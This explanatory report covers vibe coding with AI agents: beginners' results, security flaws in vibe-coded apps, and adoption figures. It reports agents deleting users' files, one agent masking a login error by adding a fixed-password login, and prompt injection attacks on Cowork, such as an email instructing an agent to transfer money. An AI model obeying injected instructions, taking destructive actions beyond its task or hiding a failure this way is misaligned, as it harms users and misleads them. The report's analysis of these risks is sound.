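*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* reports that a Romanian professor of primary education had an app for managing school trips about seven minutes after she submitted her specification to Google AI Studio. The app was a website, although she had asked for a Microsoft Access program. She and her co-author, a database expert, spent more than 24 hours testing it. The calendar control blocked birth dates that were too early, but they could still type those dates in. They could also move a school trip to the year 1. When they corrected a child's date of birth, the age on the screen didn't change. The headings in two tables of totals were shifted by one column.

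Her co-author wrote his own version in Access in about four hours, for comparison. He had also added four technical requirements to her specification, such as hiding the ID numbers the app generates. So she had some help, and the seven minutes are a poor measure of the work. But a teacher could find most of these bugs by using the app and deliberately entering wrong dates.

*Vibe coding for clinicians* describes a simpler project from a group of eye doctors with varying amounts of coding experience. One of them needed to know how many weeks had passed since each patient's last eye injection, and made a calculator for it in less than 15 minutes. It saves about 30 seconds per patient, so after 30 patients it had saved the time spent making it. The calculator's code was checked manually, as were its results, and a complete beginner could not have checked the code.

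The second example, Cataract Calendar, prints a schedule of eye drops for patients to follow after surgery. It won a hackathon, a short competition to build software, at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The winning version was a prototype, and the doctors plan further checks before they try it in routine care.

*Can you feel the vibes?* (Gama, Calegario and colleagues, 2025) is a study of a one-day hackathon for novices at a Brazilian university. Thirty-one students in nine teams had about five hours to turn an idea into an app. Of the 27 who answered a survey, 19 called their app mostly or completely functional, six partially functional and two not functional. Only three thought their app had no bugs. These are opinions about at most nine apps, since teammates could rate the same one.

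The term "novice" also fits this group only loosely. Only four of the 27 studied something other than computing, although 11 considered themselves less experienced at coding than their peers. The teams with only computing students used the AI's code as a starting point and fixed bugs by hand. No team, however, asked the organizers for technical help.

Beginners can differ widely in how much help they need. *LearnAI* (2026) describes a university tutoring program in which an education student with no coding background felt overwhelmed whenever the conversation turned to code. Her tutors started her on Lovable, a browser-based tool, and gradually introduced Claude and GitHub. After more than ten sessions, she could combine the tools herself to make materials for a conference talk. An advertising student went to one session and then built his own website and apps, according to his mother, a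 secretary in the program.

Published stories probably make vibe coding look easier than it is. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) analyzed blogs, forums and similar sources and classified 64 percent of the experiences as instant success. Only 11 percent involved a breakdown or an abandoned project. Users were less positive when surveyed directly. In February 2026, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe asked 54 non-developers, 54 novice developers and 54 professionals whether vibe coding often gave a quick flow in which everything just works. The median answer in each group was neutral (*From Prompting to Verification*, 2026).

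### When the program breaks

The three groups in that survey gave similar answers about how often the AI misunderstood them or produced code that looked right and behaved wrongly, but they responded to these problems differently. Non-developers gave a median answer of 4 on a five-point scale when asked whether they sometimes gave up on debugging because they could not understand the AI's code, compared with 3 for novices and 2 for professionals. Non-developers were also more likely than professionals to send another request instead of looking for the fault themselves. About 45 percent of professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and the only respondents who said they never did were non-developers.

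Fawzy and colleagues call vibe coding "partially democratising" because it spreads the ability to make software more widely than the ability to judge it. The survey relies on self-reports, and 25 of the 96 participants matched to an earlier questionnaire had changed how they described their experience within four weeks. Only about 6 percent of the non-developers used Claude, while 78 percent used ChatGPT, so many had probably never worked with an agent that repairs its own errors.

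Without an agent like Claude Code, a user who cannot read code may have little to give the model except the error message. Chou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Building Software by Rolling the Dice*, analyzed 20 videos about vibe coding, including seven live streams with 254 prompts. One user pasted 31 error messages in a row. Claude Code reads most error messages itself, so the user doesn't have to paste them, but it can still repeat failed fixes if the user can't suggest where to look.

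*Repair as Representational Work* (Sato, 2026) examined 18 public accounts of people building software with AI. One beginner rebuilt her project three times because she could not read the code well enough to see what had broken. In another case, a reviewer made two suggestions. The user carried out the one that could be given directly to the AI as an instruction, but gave up on the one that required a judgment about the code. Advice from an expert friend may therefore help a beginner only if the beginner can pass it on to the AI.

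A better description can sometimes get around the problem. The founder of a design software company wrote six requests without getting the screen he wanted, then attached a sketch of the layout and got it within two more requests. A teacher or a welder could draw one too. But a sketch helps more with faults visible on the screen than with errors like a slightly wrong total.

Professional developers work quite differently. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 experienced developers use agents and surveyed 99 more between August and October 2025. All 13 kept control of the design, the code or both. Two had plans of more than 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. Nine worked within their own field and carefully reviewed every change.

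Three others had unfamiliar tasks and did not necessarily read the code, so they were in something like a beginner's position. They still watched the agent's decisions closely. Two refused to let it install extra software, and one tracked down a fault with a debugger, a program for running code step by step. Their general knowledge of software helped even where they did not know the subject.

The survey shows why the developers were so careful. Five thought agents could produce code that needed no changes or checking, and 23 disagreed. Two found agents suitable for work that depends on business rules or knowledge of a field, while 15 did not. That partly supports Anthropic's emphasis on domain expertise, since somebody has to supply the rules. Experience did not always prevent frustration. One professional asked for an animated web banner about 30 times and never got what they had in mind.

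These developers used models from before Opus 4.5, and Huang and colleagues deliberately recruited survey participants who were interested in AI. But checking code has remained difficult with newer models. In *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a November study of 33 students who had built projects with agents, 61 percent believed they could instruct the agent well enough to get the right result, but only 36 percent believed they could tell whether its code was correct. Most of these students had already worked in software development, many as interns.

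### Experiments in 2026

The best test would give complete beginners and programmers the same tasks and the same agent, and have someone else check the results. Nobody seems to have run it yet. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 266 sources published up to September. The open challenges it identifies include limited empirical evidence and limited coverage of different groups of users. Of the 146 sources that dealt directly with vibe coding, 54 were empirical studies and 45 were people's reports of their own experience.

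Thorgeirsson and colleagues came closest to measuring how often people without a coding background succeed, in a study of 100 students whose results depended only weakly on how much computer science they knew. *Vibe Coding for Visualization Implementation* (2026) compared eight novices with eight experts, but the novices were new only to a particular charting tool, and all of them had vibe coded before.

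*FlowCheck* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, the open model DeepSeek V3 and Lovable with the same scripted requests instead of real users. Each system had to build four applications, then add a feature, reorganize the code and change a feature. The researchers compared the results with expectations they had written down in advance and found 23 failures, about two for each application on each system. There were failures on every system and in every application. A real user would have noticed some of them and asked for repairs, so the final programs would have been better, but the test gives an idea of how much a beginner has to notice.

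*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), an experiment in industry, suggests that practice with AI matters as well as knowledge of the subject. Developers worked on robotics tasks for two days. With an agent, they finished three of 12 tasks on the first day and one of nine on the second, compared with nine of 12 and five of nine without AI. The developer who had used AI the most finished the only task completed with the agent on the second day. The most experienced robotics engineer finished none with it that day, and a colleague who rarely or never used AI finished none with it on either day.

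The sample of people and tasks is too small to establish a general rule, and robotics may be harder for an agent than a website or a calculator. But the participants were trained developers who knew their field, and they still did not always succeed. On the first day, their problems were mostly the agent's mistakes and learning how to use it. By the second day, they struggled mainly to explain the task, which Gorman expected to stay hard.

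## Whether software made by non-programmers is safe to use and maintain

A program can do everything its maker wanted and still expose the data of people who rely on it, or stop working when they need it. Claude Code can also delete or leak files on the maker's own computer while it is working. Backups and narrow permissions protect the maker from the agent, but the people who rely on the finished program have to trust its maker.

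### What the agent can do to the user's files

An ordinary chatbot in a browser can give bad advice, but it can't delete a user's files, as Claude Code can. In *How shifting risk to users makes Claude Code more powerful*, Lee (2026) attributed the difference between Claude Code and such chatbots to "a different philosophy about risk and responsibility" rather than any single feature. Keeping an AI away from users' files prevents many accidents, but also a lot of useful work. Claude Code users accept the risk of those accidents so that the AI can do that work.

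Lee gives the example of Matt Yglesias, a political writer who is not a programmer. Yglesias put the data from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, in a folder, and Claude writes scripts to answer his questions about it. The risk is low because he could download the data again. Giving Claude the same access to someone's only copy of their family photographs is much more dangerous.

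In February 2026, The Atlantic described how Cowork deleted 15 years of family photos after a venture capitalist asked it to organize his wife's desktop, according to gu-log's *The Atlantic Declares* (2026). The story rests on posts on X by the man himself, Nick Davidov, so AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*, which dates it to 7 February, treats it as an allegation. Davidov had given Cowork permission to delete temporary Office files, but it also tried to rename something and deleted a folder of more than 15,000 photos, according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*. In a screenshot quoted in Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, Claude said its script had run a delete command on what it took to be a separate, empty folder. The command bypassed the Trash, and Apple's backup program, Time Machine, did not help.

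gu-log's summary omits that Davidov found a way to get the photos back. Apple's support staff pointed him to an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days, and he watched tens of thousands of files load. The feature could not have helped him if he had noticed the loss a couple of months later.

Davidov may not be a non-programmer, since Landymore calls him a developer. Other developers have had similar accidents. In March, Alexey Grigorev described how Claude Code had deleted two and a half years of a website's records and the snapshots meant for recovering them. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports that Claude had advised against the setup he was considering. The problem persists with newer models. AInauten's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes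 how the agent mistook a developer's home folder for a temporary backup. Knowing how to code offers limited protection against this. A backup that the agent cannot reach works better, and non-programmers can make one too.

Anthropic had given much the same advice when it launched Cowork. It warned of "potentially destructive actions" and suggested limiting Cowork to one folder and keeping separate backups, ITPro reported. Willison found that Cowork ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the rest of the Mac. The virtual machine kept Cowork out of folders the user had not shared, but it did not protect the files in shared folders.

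### Hidden instructions

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the AI will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the AI follows them as if they came from the user. This can work because a language model receives both the user's request and the material as text, and cannot always distinguish the user's instructions from others in that text. In an example from Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, a user asks for a summary of their emails, and one email contains an instruction to transfer $1,000 to the sender's account.

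Anthropic explains that the attack requires Claude to be able both to read material from outside the sources the user trusts and to do something that could harm the user. Removing either ability makes an attack harder, but often makes the agent less useful. Joe Bacus, the welder, connected his assistant to his email, where anyone can write to him. Letting the assistant do more without asking saves him more office work, but also increases what an attacker could do with it.

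Two days after Cowork's launch, researchers at the security company PromptArmor documented a way to steal a user's files through hidden instructions. The attack exploited a weakness known before Cowork existed, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*. Anthropic had told users to monitor Claude for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Willison thought it unfair to ask this of non-programmers. He assumed Anthropic had impressive defenses, but pointed out that no filter can guarantee it will stop future attacks.

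In February, Anthropic listed two protections in Cowork. It trained the model to refuse malicious instructions and scanned incoming material for them. By October it had added several more. Claude's code now runs in a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers and cannot reach the user's home or company network. Claude asks before opening each application on the user's screen and before permanently deleting any file. In automatic mode, it reviews each action for safety before carrying it out.

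The deletion prompt can prevent accidents like Davidov's if the user reads it and knows what is in the folder. It reduces some of the risk that Lee described, but users remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, and the advice to watch for suspicious actions still applies.

### How Moltbook worked and still left its database open

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became famous within days at the end of January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, wrote on X that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it and that AI made his vision for the technical architecture a reality. Agents posted, commented and voted as intended. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how the cloud security company's researchers browsed the site like normal users on 31 January and found a way into the whole database within minutes.

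Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a database service that many vibe coders use because it is easy to set up. A visitor's browser receives a key with the page and can use it to request data. Supabase designed this key to be public, and anyone can find it in the page's code. Database rules, called row-level security, are supposed to protect the data by limiting which records each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules on its tables, so anyone with the key could read everything in them.

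Schlicht could have tested the site for weeks without noticing the fault. Its pages request only the data they need to display, so they look the same with or without the rules. To find the fault, someone has to query the database directly for other data, and a person who doesn't know this is possible won't think to try it.

The exposed data included 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million tokens, each of which would let a stranger take over an agent's account. It also included 4,060 private conversations between agents, some containing keys to OpenAI accounts. Wiz could also edit existing posts. According to the database, about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, and a Wiz researcher told Fortune (2026) that he could have registered a million more in minutes.

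Wiz traced the problem to a single setting, but fixing it fully took several rounds. The first fix secured three tables. Wiz then found that it could still change posts, and later that more tables were open. The last fix came a little over three hours after Wiz's first message. Moltbook's fame had attracted specialists who helped for free, and a small shop with a booking page could not count on such help.

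Schlicht is the chief executive of Octane AI, according to Neowin. He may well know how to program, since he planned the technical architecture. Neither his statement nor Wiz's report identifies the AI tool he used. Moltbook is therefore an example of code that nobody reviewed properly, but not clearly of a beginner's mistake. Stash, the app for saving articles, is a better example of a beginner's mistake, because Kevin Roose cannot code and did not notice that it exposed his login credentials.

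### Two surveys of apps on the open web

In May 2026, the Israeli security company RedAccess published the results of a large search for exposed apps. Its researchers used Google and Bing to look for apps hosted on the domains of Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reported 380,000 publicly accessible items, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. WIRED's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data* instead reported more than 5,000 apps with virtually no security, about 40 percent of which (close to 2,000) seemed to expose sensitive data.

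Axios's numbers work out to 1.3 percent of all the items found, while WIRED's 40 percent covers only apps that already lacked security. Neither figure measures how often apps that needed protection lacked it. Many pages, such as Casey Newton's website on Netlify, are meant to be public and contain nothing secret.

Axios verified several exposed apps, including one with a British cabinet supplier's unredacted customer service conversations and another with a Brazilian bank's internal financial information. RedAccess also found conversations with patients at a care facility for children. WIRED could not confirm that the data it saw was real, and the owner of Base44 said that two of the examples looked like tests. But the apparent owners of a few dozen apps confirmed to RedAccess that the apps had exposed data.

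Some of the tools made new apps public unless the user changed a setting. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, pointed out that users can change it at any time with a single click, but this helps only people who realize their app is public. Dor Zvi, who runs RedAccess, said that his mother uses Lovable and that he doubts she will think about who should have access to what.

Zvi and Axios describe the makers as employees without engineering training, but nobody surveyed them. The tools also differ from Claude Code, which normally saves a program on the user's own computer. Publishing the program takes another step, so a beginner is less likely to publish one by accident.

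Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) included Claude Code in a more careful study, *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. They searched the code-sharing site GitHub for traces that Claude Code and Lovable leave in a project, and kept 9,041 applications in which AI had made the first saved change and at least 90 percent of both the changes and the lines of code. They then randomly picked 200 of the 984 web apps in this set that were live on the internet.

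The researchers audited each app with four combinations of AI agents and security instructions, which produced 11,150 reports of possible faults. They merged the duplicates and discarded faults that an attacker could not exploit. Two researchers then independently checked each remaining fault and kept it only if both judged it exploitable, which left 1,186. Of the 200 apps, 182 (91 percent) had at least one fault, and the median among those apps was six. The researchers rated about two-thirds of the faults high or critical in severity.

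The most common kind of flaw, found in 64 percent of the apps, was a missing or incomplete check on what a visitor may see or do, as at Moltbook. In one app, a comment in the login code was a reminder to add a password check later. Nobody added it, so anyone who entered a registered email address could log in as that user. The owner would have typed an address and a password, got in, and concluded that the login worked.

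These results are better evidence about agents than about beginners. Deng and colleagues chose projects by how much of the code AI had written, so the sample may include professionals who let an agent write nearly everything. All of the makers had put documented code on GitHub, which suggests that many knew something about programming. Better instructions and an agent set up with security in mind reduced faults but did not eliminate them. A beginner can ask for a secure app, and probably should, but will find it hard to tell whether the agent has made one.

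### Professionals' mistakes and private projects

Defenders of vibe coding can reply that professionals make the same mistakes. Zvi compared the exposed apps to earlier leaks from Amazon's storage service, where confusing settings led companies as large as Verizon to expose data. Anthropic also had a leak with Claude Code, which *VibeGuard* (2026) attributes entirely to a setting for how the program was packaged, not to an error in its code.

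A fair assessment would compare beginners' software with professionals', but the available figures don't. *VibeGuard* cites a measurement by the code-review company CodeRabbit, which found 1.7 times as many issues in AI-generated code as in human-written code, regardless of whether a beginner or a professional was in charge. Deng and colleagues put their 64 percent next to a reference figure of under 4 percent for the same kind of fault in applications generally, but they warn against comparing the two directly because the data and methods differ so much. Four AI auditors examining one app closely will find more faults than a routine scan.

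Nobody seems to have audited apps that beginners and professionals made for the same purpose with the same agent. The most likely difference is in how well each group checks the code. Jha et al. (2026) point out in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* that people with limited programming knowledge may not recognize a vulnerability. Telling beginners to be careful may not help much, since Fawzy and colleagues cite earlier research in which people without training often could not detect errors in AI-generated code even after an explicit warning.

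Many projects need little protection because their failure would do little harm. If Sam Hindes's laundry sorter fails, for example, a girl gets her sister's T-shirt. *Vibe coding for clinicians*, a paper by eye doctors, sorts software into three tiers, with stricter safeguards where failure would do more harm. For a personal tool that uses no patient data and affects no clinical decision, the main safeguard is the maker's own testing and judgment, plus a basic record of the requests and the logic. A tool for a whole department, such as a scheduling program, needs a second person to review its logic and a named person to maintain it, and the hospital's IT team should know about it. The third tier is software whose failure could harm a patient, and the paper advises against using vibe coding alone for it.

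Most of January's success stories belong in the lowest tier. Sarah Haggard's book list moved out of that tier when she let strangers create accounts, although the program may have looked much the same to her before and after. Chris Roberts's AlertAssist also needs more care, even if it leaks nothing, because people could be harmed if a message never went out.

### Repairs after the first version

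Software that depends on other services needs repairs even if nobody edits it. If Newton's podcast service changed the address or format of its episode list, new episodes would stop appearing on his website, and he would have to notice and fix this himself. Opening Claude Code in the same folder and describing the problem would probably be enough, because the fault is so visible. Bacus would find it harder to notice a fault in his weekly list of job leads. If one source stopped working, the list would only get shorter, as it might in any slow week.

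Having the agent do the repairs also creates risks. In Deng and colleagues' audit, about 18 percent of the faults came from changing or fixing an existing app. In one project, the agent added a check on who could use the app's functions but applied it only to new functions, leaving 11 older ones unprotected. In another, the agent got around a login error by adding a second way to log in, with a fixed password written into the code. A beginner who had complained about the error would have seen it disappear and could have assumed the login was fixed.

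Nobody seems to have followed beginners' programs for months to see how many still work. The broader evidence on maintenance is thin and mostly about developers. In a review by Siddeeq and colleagues, most comparable sources reported that vibe coding saved time at first but made software harder to maintain later. The reviewers rated the evidence for both effects as weak because some sources found the opposite. Fawzy and colleagues cite a study of open-source projects that adopted a coding agent. Work sped up for a while, but the code became lastingly more complex, which was associated with slower work later.

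Many projects may never be repaired. In Deng and colleagues' collection, the median time between the first and last saved change was just over eight days. Some of these apps were perhaps finished and others very new, but many of the makers may have abandoned them.

*Vibe coding for clinicians* recommends habits that would make later repairs easier: saving a copy of the project at each milestone, keeping the most important requests, and asking the AI to build the program from clearly named parts. A beginner can do all of this without reading code, and it would also help whoever has to take over the program. If Bacus were ill for a month, for example, one of the three other people in his business would have to keep his assistant running.

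Spreadsheets are the nearest precedent for software that untrained people build and their colleagues depend on. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii collected audits of spreadsheets that organizations were using, and most of the spreadsheets contained errors. Organizations kept using spreadsheets anyway, so frequent errors alone are unlikely to stop people from vibe coding.

Other people can at least read a spreadsheet's formulas. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, obtained the spreadsheet behind an influential economics paper on government debt and saw that a formula left out five countries. The median app in Deng and colleagues' collection had 8,254 lines of code in 100 files. A colleague who inherited an app that size could ask an agent to explain the code, but would have little way to check the explanation.

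## Who took up Claude Code after January 2026

If Boris Cherny's comparison to the printing press is right, programming should be spreading well beyond the technology industry. Claude Code did grow fast that winter. Anthropic announced on 12 February that its weekly users had doubled since 1 January (quoted in Willison 2026). The tool's run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, had more than doubled to over $2.5 billion.

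Anthropic did not say who the new users were, but the two figures together suggest something about them. If most had been hobbyists on $20 plans, average revenue per user would probably have fallen, unless existing customers had also started spending much more.

### American adults in general

Surveys of random samples are the best guide to how many people use AI tools. In February, 51 percent of American adults did not use AI chatbots at all, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). In early March, the polling company Ipsos (2026), working for the research institute Epoch AI, asked 2,021 American adults which AI services they had used in the past week. Thirty-one percent named ChatGPT and 3 percent named Claude. The 3 percent includes people who only chat with Claude, so the share using Claude Code must have been smaller.

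Ipsos also asked everyone who had used AI that week whether they had ever used a system that completed tasks autonomously. Nine percent had, which is between 4 and 5 percent of all adults. That figure includes agents from any company, used for any purpose, so fewer had used one to make software.

Epoch AI repeated the question about services twice by the end of April, and Claude's share was 4.4 and then 4.3 percent. Only Claude's rise was statistically significant, and barely so. A trend that strong would appear by chance about 4.5 percent of the time, and with nine services tested, one could easily appear significant by luck. Even if the rise was real, more than 95 percent of adults had not used Claude in any form that week.

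By July, many people used AI for parts of their jobs. For Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), Ipsos asked 1,106 employed adults about ten common tasks. Among people whose work included designing computer systems or software, 57 percent used AI for it, compared with 46 percent for analyzing data and 25 percent for maintaining records. However, AI did all or nearly all of the work for only 10 percent of the people who designed computer systems or software, and for less than 7 percent of those doing any other task. Beginners need Claude Code to do nearly all of the programming, and few workers were using AI that way yet.

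### Social scientists

Quantitative social scientists should be among the easiest people outside software to win over, because many of them already write code to analyze data. The best evidence about them is Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), which surveyed 1,260 researchers in late February and March. Of these, 81 percent had used generative AI in their research, but only 20 percent regularly used a coding agent.

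The 81 percent includes anyone who had ever used AI for research, while the 20 percent includes only people who used a command-line tool such as Claude Code or Codex more than once a week. A political scientist who had tried Claude Code once for research would count only toward the 81 percent, so more than a fifth had probably tried an agent. Among those who used agents regularly, 86 percent used Claude Code.

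The share of researchers who used an agent varied by field: 39 percent in economics, 25 percent in political science, 6 percent each in public health and communication, and 4 percent in education. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used one, and tenured professors were less than half as likely to. Researchers at top universities were 40 percent more likely than others to use one.

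Researchers with typically male names were more than twice as likely to use an agent as those with typically female names. The gap remained when Anthropic compared people in the same field and at the same career stage. It was slightly larger among researchers who had already used AI in their work, so women avoiding AI altogether does not explain the gap.

Anthropic recruited the respondents for an experiment that offered them Claude Max, its most expensive individual subscription. That probably attracted people who were curious about AI tools, and Anthropic expects them to be heavier users than the researchers who did not reply, so the true figure for the profession may be below 20 percent. But the survey missed anyone who used agents only through a desktop app, because Cowork was just a month old and Anthropic asked only about command-line tools. If researchers in education preferred the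 app because they found the terminal intimidating, the real difference between them and economists was smaller than the survey found.

Among researchers who used AI but did not use agents regularly, 77 percent had it write code for analyzing data. They probably ran the code themselves, as people did before coding agents, and many would have known how. An agent would help them less than it helps a beginner, who may not know how to run the code.

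### Anthropic's customers

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. For the June report, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to a sample of each person's sessions. Only 12 percent of these users were women. Among people in similar occupations, the share of sessions that took place in Claude Code was 6.3 percentage points lower for women than for men. Women spent more time in chat, where they tended to work through a task with Claude instead of handing it over.

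About 30 percent of the respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 percent of the American workforce. Managers made up 23 percent, compared with 7 percent of the workforce, while people in transport, food preparation and construction were underrepresented. Respondents chose to take part, and Anthropic left out anyone with fewer than five sessions, so the percentages do not describe its customers exactly. But computing's share of the respondents was close to its share of Claude's use. Joe Bacus, the welder whose story appeared in several publications, is probably an unusual customer.

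In its March report, Anthropic (2026) studied conversations from one week in February and found that they succeeded about 5 percentage points more often for people who had signed up at least six months earlier. The difference was still about 4 points after Anthropic controlled for the task, the model, the user's country and other factors. Claude judged which conversations had succeeded.

People may get better at using Claude with practice, so January's newcomers may have been doing better by the summer. But early adopters may have been more skilled from the start, and people who got little out of Claude may have stopped using it within six months.

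The newcomers also had different interests. Between November and February, personal conversations rose from 35 to 42 percent of the total on Claude's website. Anthropic attributes part of this rise to an increase in sign-ups from around February, which brought in more casual users. Newer users typically asked for haikus, sports scores and party food ideas, while long-standing users were more likely to ask about AI research or managing versions of code. Meanwhile, coding was moving from the website to Claude Code. January's publicity about Claude Code may therefore have brought Anthropic many customers who never used the tool.

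Use also spread unevenly between places. From August to February, the five American states with the highest use per person fell from 30 to 24 percent of the national total, adjusted for population, while the top 20 countries rose from 45 to 48 percent of the world total.

The June report has some evidence about home projects. Personal use makes up a smaller share of Claude Code use than of chat, but the share rises at weekends. Requests about backend architecture and debugging then become less common, while requests about games, automated trading and the design of AI agents become more common. The requests about games might come from beginners, but the other two sound more like the hobbies of people who already know some programming.

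The typical Claude Code user also seems to be a heavy one. Anthropic reported in June that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, whereas Casey Newton's website took about an hour. There could still be many light users, but the average suggests that much of the use comes from people who rely on Claude Code for their jobs.

### What office workers use agents for

Cowork, the version of Claude Code for non-developers, has spread mainly as an office tool. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) reports on 1.2 million sessions from May, which an automated system sorted by kind of work. Business operations, such as pulling scattered updates into a single report, accounted for 33.4 percent, and writing and other content for 16.4 percent. Software development accounted for 8.7 percent, and setting up and running software systems for another 7 percent.

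Some of those software sessions must have come from developers, since the categories describe the work, not the worker's job. Even if all of them had come from beginners, they would make up only about one Cowork session in six. Anthropic capped the number of sessions it sampled each hour, so the study does not show how many people use Cowork or how fast it is growing.

OpenAI has published similar figures for Codex, Claude Code's main rival. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2 June 2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users. About 20 percent were knowledge workers, whose number was growing more than three times as fast as that of developers. Slightly more than 5 percent were personal users, according to Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets*. OpenAI also reported 137 times as many non-developers with individual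 accounts as in August 2025. Few non-programmers used Codex then, so even modest growth would have produced a large multiple.

These figures are easy to misread because OpenAI does not define developers by their jobs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) explains that an automated system labels people by what they most often ask Codex to do, so anyone who mostly asks for software counts as a developer. Sam Hindes, the assistant principal who made the laundry sorter, would count as a developer if he had used Codex. An engineer who mostly used it to write memos would count as a non-developer. The rapid growth among "non-developers" is therefore growth in reports, spreadsheets and other work that is not software. People who cannot program but are building apps are counted with the developers and not shown separately.

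Anthropic's study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions avoided this problem by sorting people by occupation. It found fast growth among managers, salespeople and lawyers, which is better evidence that Claude Code spread beyond programmers.

Johnston and colleagues, all OpenAI employees or paid contractors, also measured how many existing customers had taken up Codex by June. Fewer than 1 percent of active ChatGPT or Codex users with personal accounts had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3 percent of those with business accounts.

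Within businesses, Codex use depended heavily on the job. Measured by amount of text, Codex produced 26.8 percent of the average engineer's AI output and 1.9 percent of the average legal worker's. It produced 17.6 percent of the legal group's total output, though, as most people in the group had not used it and a few used it a great deal.

### Sales teams and lawyers at AI companies

Cherny has said half of Anthropic's sales team used Claude Code every week. This shows that people in sales can learn to use it, but it is weak evidence about other workplaces. Anthropic's salespeople have to know the product to sell it, and they can ask the people who built it for help. They could also have used it every week without making any software.

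OpenAI's records show how much adoption at an AI company can differ from adoption elsewhere. In January 2026, its engineers got more than half of their AI output from Codex, while people in legal and recruiting jobs hardly used it. Codex's share of AI output in those departments rose to about 20 percent by early April and then to about 75 percent within a month. Over this period, the tool improved, and OpenAI held training sessions, asked staff for feedback, and put no limit on how much they could use it.

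Johnston and colleagues call OpenAI "an unusually favorable environment" for agents and do not consider it representative of organizations today, but they suggest it may show what will happen elsewhere once the obstacles are gone. Some other employers are also promoting the tools. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Microsoft was encouraging even non-developers to use Claude Code, although Microsoft sells a competing product.

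### Price, setup and awareness

Setup has become much easier since January. Cowork originally worked only while its window was open on the user's computer. Anthropic removed that restriction in July, when it brought Cowork to the web and phones, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic brings Cowork out of the desktop and onto web and mobile* (2026) reported. In September, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* announced that the two were merging on the Pro and Max plans. Enterprise customers got the combined version in October, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026). They can now give Claude long tasks in the same place they ask it questions.

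The price has also fallen for some people, but it may not have been the main obstacle. People with free ChatGPT accounts gained access to Codex around the launch of its desktop app in February. By June, 1 percent of individual users were using Codex. That share should have been much higher if the subscription price had been the only obstacle, though limits on free use may have discouraged some people.

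Employees often don't pay for these tools themselves. In the March survey by Ipsos, 1 percent of adults paid for a Claude subscription, and another 1 percent had one through an employer or school. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026), an article on Anthropic's October filing to sell shares to the public, reports that enterprise users who do not code average less than $75 a month. A large company can easily afford that for a tool that saves its staff a few hours. Claude Opus 5.5 does the same task for 40 percent less than Claude Opus 5, but someone on a fixed monthly plan benefits only if their usage limits allow more work as a result.

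It is harder to tell how much awareness has improved. In January, Alex Lieberman of Morning Brew thought most of the world had not noticed Claude Code. The merger with chat should help, because subscribers no longer have to know that a separate product exists. But people also need to think of something worth making. OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters surely knew about Codex in January and did not have to pay for it, yet they hardly used it until the tool improved and the company began teaching them. Teachers and shop owners usually have no employer offering such training, so they depend on a friend, a podcast or their own curiosity to learn what an agent could do for them.

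## What has happened to programming jobs

While beginners were trying Claude Code, two senior people at Anthropic predicted how soon AI would change the work of professional programmers. Journalists turned both predictions into warnings that the profession was about to disappear. It had not disappeared by December 2026. American technology companies were hiring far fewer graduates than before the pandemic, but experienced programmers were doing much better.

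### What Amodei and Cherny predicted

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a forecast at the World Economic Forum in Davos in the third week of January. According to *'We're 6-12 Months Away From AI Doing Everything Software Engineers Do'* (Rahul M, 2026), he began with "I think… I don't know…" and then said we might be six to twelve months from a model doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do "end to end", which would be between late July 2026 and late January 2027.

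Amodei was predicting what a model would be able to do, not how many engineers would have jobs. Press reports soon presented his prediction less cautiously. Small (2026) wrote in *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers* that Amodei was not completely certain about the timing but believed engineers "may soon be an extinct species". On 23 January, an account of the Davos meetings in Fortune (2026) attributed to him the claim that engineers were "six to 12 months from being obsolete".

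On Lenny Rachitsky's podcast in February, Boris Cherny predicted that by the end of 2026 "everyone is going to be a product manager, and everyone codes", as quoted by Munis. He also expected the title "software engineer" to "start to go away" and "builder" to replace it. Fortune ran the story under a headline suggesting that engineers could go extinct within the year.

Cherny would be right that the title would start to go away if a few companies renamed their engineers, even if no one lost a job. His claim that everyone would code is bolder. If he meant people in general, he was far off, since fewer than one in twenty American adults used Claude in any given week that spring. He may have meant everyone on a software team, which was already true of his own team, including the person who handled finance.

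### How much of an engineer's work the models do

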